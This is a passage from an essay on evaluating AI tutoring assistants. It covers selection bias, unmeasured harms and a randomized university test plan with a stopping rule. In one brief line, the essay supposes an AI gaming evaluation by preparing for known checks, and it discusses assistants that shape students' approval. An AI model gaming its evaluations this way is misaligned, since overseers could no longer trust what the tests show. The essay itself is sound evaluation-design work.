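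Reporting only on a favourable group can also hide harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* links a practice pattern on Codeforces to AI use. Ordinary users with this pattern improved more slowly, but those on the rosters of two elite contests did not. Such contests forbid AI, so they tend to admit people who have kept practising. A developer who studied only the contestants could conclude that the pattern is harmless.

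Finally, the AI could neglect whatever nobody measures. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Turkey, by Sungu and others, that gave secondary teachers an AI tool. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, though test scores didn't change significantly overall. Similarly, an AI could raise a girl's mathematics score by taking up the hours she used to spend on the cello. A fall in some ability outside the target would be a sign of this neglect. It is easiest to find if outsiders wait until training is over to choose what to check, because the AI can then no longer prepare for it.

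### A test plan

Suppose a university wants to know whether its assistant should coach history students by default, while still writing an essay for anyone who insists. It could test this with students who agree to take part:

1. Every student writes an essay under supervision, without AI. The university then randomly gives her an assistant that coaches, an assistant that writes essays on request, or no assistant, which makes her part of the control group.
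2. At the end of term and a year later, all the students write another supervised essay. Markers who don't know the groups score it, and the university counts everyone who started, including those who always refused the coaching.
3. The university also tests how well students judge sources, how long they persist with a hard problem and how well they work with others. Outsiders choose one further capacity and keep it secret from the developer.
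4. After the last test, the university tells each student how her assistant tried to influence her, shows her how her own work changed, and asks whether she would choose the same assistant again.
5. Before the trial begins, the university publishes the results that would make it stop.

Students in the control group will probably use some other AI at home. The university can ask them about it but can't prevent it, so the trial would compare the university's assistant with what students do otherwise, rather than with no AI use. The university needs that comparison to decide on a default. The supervised essays show whether students have developed an ability. To find out whether they keep exercising it, the university would have to ask them what they have written since.

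Either assistant may have taught a student to like what it did, so her later approval is only weak evidence in its favour. Her regret is stronger evidence against it, particularly if her writing has improved and she has seen her results. She may think the improvement wasn't worth the evenings it took, which essay scores don't measure.

The stopping rule might be to end coaching if supervised essays are clearly worse than the control group's, if any other tested capacity falls by more than an agreed amount, or if more than a quarter of the students regret the coaching. The university should allow for chance when it sets these limits. If it tests five capacities and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the results are independent, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

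The rule should also cover the most likely result, no clear difference, because a company selling a coaching assistant will be tempted to keep it running until a better study comes along. If the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain and didn't find one, the assistant should go back to writing the essay when a student asks for it. Coaching takes students' time and makes them ask twice for what they want, and the only justification was that they would grow.
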